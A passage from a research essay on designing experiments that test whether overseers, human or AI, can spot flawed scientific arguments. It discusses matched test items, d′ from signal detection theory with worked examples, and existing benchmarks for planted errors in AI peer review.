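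Matched versions are necessary because an overseer could otherwise do well just by recognizing a suspicious type of argument. Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, found this problem in tests of fallacy detection. For example, citing a climatologist on the climate can be a sound appeal to authority, although it resembles the fallacy of citing a talk-show host. The tests contained almost no sound arguments of this kind, with only 3 in a sample of 183 items labelled as non-fallacious. A trained classifier wrongly flagged 16.6% of one test's own non-fallacious items, but 58.9% of sound arguments written to match that test's fallacies. The difference was smaller for Claude Sonnet 5, and it reversed when the researchers asked only whether an argument was fallacious, and not for the type of fallacy.

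Each participant would see only one version of an item, since comparing the versions would reveal the answer. The experimenters would randomly assign participants to judge the arguments with no help, with an AI critic's objections, with a debate, or with the argument in a structured format. Everyone would have the same amount of time. The AI systems that provide help shouldn't be told which version the experimenters consider flawed, and the critic must be free to find nothing wrong. The experimenters should also record how well those systems judge the arguments on their own, because people with AI help sometimes do no better than they would by accepting the AI's judgment.

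A structured format also makes the argument longer, and length alone may affect the verdict. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), five AI overseers judged restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the customer's requirements. The overseers caught 99–100% of these errors, but they rejected more of the correct recommendations when these came with a more detailed account of how the recommending system had checked them. In the worst case, the share of correct recommendations rejected rose from 58% to 96%. The experiment on level shifts should therefore include a version with extra text that adds no relevant information.

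Overseers would get one point for the right verdict and another for identifying the premise that fails or lacks support. Someone who rejects the reviewers' argument because "AI can't review research" has reached the right verdict without finding the level shift. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) shows how much these two abilities can differ. In one part of the collection, AI systems assessed arguments about whether a computer program was correct. The best system identified the error in 77% of the arguments that reached the wrong verdict about the program, but in only 40% of a separate set that reached the right verdict for the wrong reasons. Human experts managed 60% and 26%, so some of those errors may be hard to describe consistently. Level shifts with true conclusions could be difficult for the same reason.

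Such an experiment needs a fair number of participants. Suppose that overseers detect 60% of the flawed arguments without help and 80% with it, a slightly larger gain than debate produced for human judges in Carro and colleagues' experiment. For an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, the experimenters would need about 80 independent judgements of flawed arguments in each condition. With four conditions and an equal number of judgements of sound arguments, the total is roughly 650. If help raised detection only to 70%, they would need more than four times as many.

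To stop AI systems from relying on textbook knowledge, some items could concern invented worlds like Chauhan's, where a simulator supplies the right answer.

### Why both error rates matter

An overseer who rejects every argument will catch every level shift. The experiment therefore has to measure how often an overseer rejects flawed arguments (the hit rate) and how often they reject sound ones (the false-alarm rate).

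*Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026) tests automatic checks meant to reject research proposals that copy published work. One check rejected all 380 disguised copies. When the researchers removed the original work from the collection it searched, the check still rejected 359 of them, although it no longer had anything to compare them with.

Signal detection theory combines the two rates into one measure of how well an overseer distinguishes flawed arguments from sound ones:

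d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. d′ is based on the assumption that every argument arouses some amount of suspicion, and that the overseer rejects arguments whose suspicion is above a certain threshold. The suspicion levels of sound and flawed arguments are assumed to form two bell curves of the same width, and d′ is the distance between their centres. If d′ is zero, the overseer can't tell sound arguments from flawed ones.

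An overseer who catches 80% of level shifts with 15% false alarms has

d′ = 0.84 − (−1.04) ≈ 1.9

and one who catches 95% with 50% false alarms has

d′ = 1.64 − 0 ≈ 1.6

The second overseer catches more but is worse at telling the arguments apart. If the first overseer lowered their threshold until they also caught 95%, their false alarm rate would be about 41%, compared with the second overseer's 50%.

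That doesn't settle which overseer a company should use if it adjusts neither. If 50 of 1,000 arguments contained a level shift, the second overseer would catch seven or eight more of them than the first but reject about 330 more sound arguments, which is about 44 extra false alarms for each extra catch. A company deciding whether to release a dangerous AI system might accept this, while one sorting routine reports probably wouldn't. Asking the first overseer to be stricter would be better than using the second, because it would add about 33 false alarms per extra catch.

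These calculations also rely on a model, which assumes that suspicion forms two bell curves of equal width. Real suspicion may not fit that assumption. Experimenters can check this by asking overseers how confident they are and calculating d′ at several confidence thresholds. If the values differ a lot, a single d′ is misleading.

### What existing datasets offer

The collection by Recchia and colleagues comes closest to what an experiment on scalable oversight needs. Its five datasets cover medicine, mathematics, science, programming, and a mixture of law, surgery and Lojban. Experts confirmed which solutions were correct and described or located the errors in the flawed ones, so the collection can be used to measure how often overseers detect flawed solutions, wrongly flag correct ones, and locate the errors. But most of the flawed solutions also reach a wrong answer, which gives the overseer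 an extra clue, and none of the datasets was designed to vary whether a model applies while keeping the derivation the same.

Other datasets plant errors in real papers. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used AI systems to insert 713 errors that each undermine one of a paper's main claims. GPT-5, the best system tested, located the error in its first three guesses 19% of the time and in its first ten 39% of the time. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) planted errors in mathematics, factual claims, reasoning and experimental design, across eight fields. The best review system caught 71.6% of them. Both tests measure how many planted errors a system finds, but not how many of its other objections are wrong. When Nguyen and colleagues let the public use one of the review systems, users complained most often about false positives and minor quibbles.

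*Auditing AI peer reviewers* also includes clean copies of its 30 papers, and most systems had false-positive rates below 10% on them. Its 357 planted errors concern mathematics, numbers, citations and general inconsistencies, and no category covers conclusions that are too broad. Some errors in Litvak's test concern whether results generalize, but that test didn't measure false positives. The exaggerated claims in *ScientistCrew* (2026) are closer to level shifts, but the researchers planted them to test that system's own claim auditor.

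Experimenters could adapt any of these by finding a paper that shows why its model applies, then changing the one fact that the model's applicability depends on. They would have to make the change consistently throughout the paper. If the methods section describes a test on adults and the results section mentions teenagers, an AI reviewer can flag the contradiction without considering whether the model applies.

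Another possibility is to measure overstatement from an argument's wording. Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, found no dedicated measure of overclaiming, so they used the certainty of the language as a partial substitute. This could catch an author who turns "may" into "will", but it can't determine whether a model applies. "The period is 2.01 seconds" sounds equally certain whether a pendulum swings 5° or 90°, although the small-angle formula that gives this number is inaccurate at 90°.
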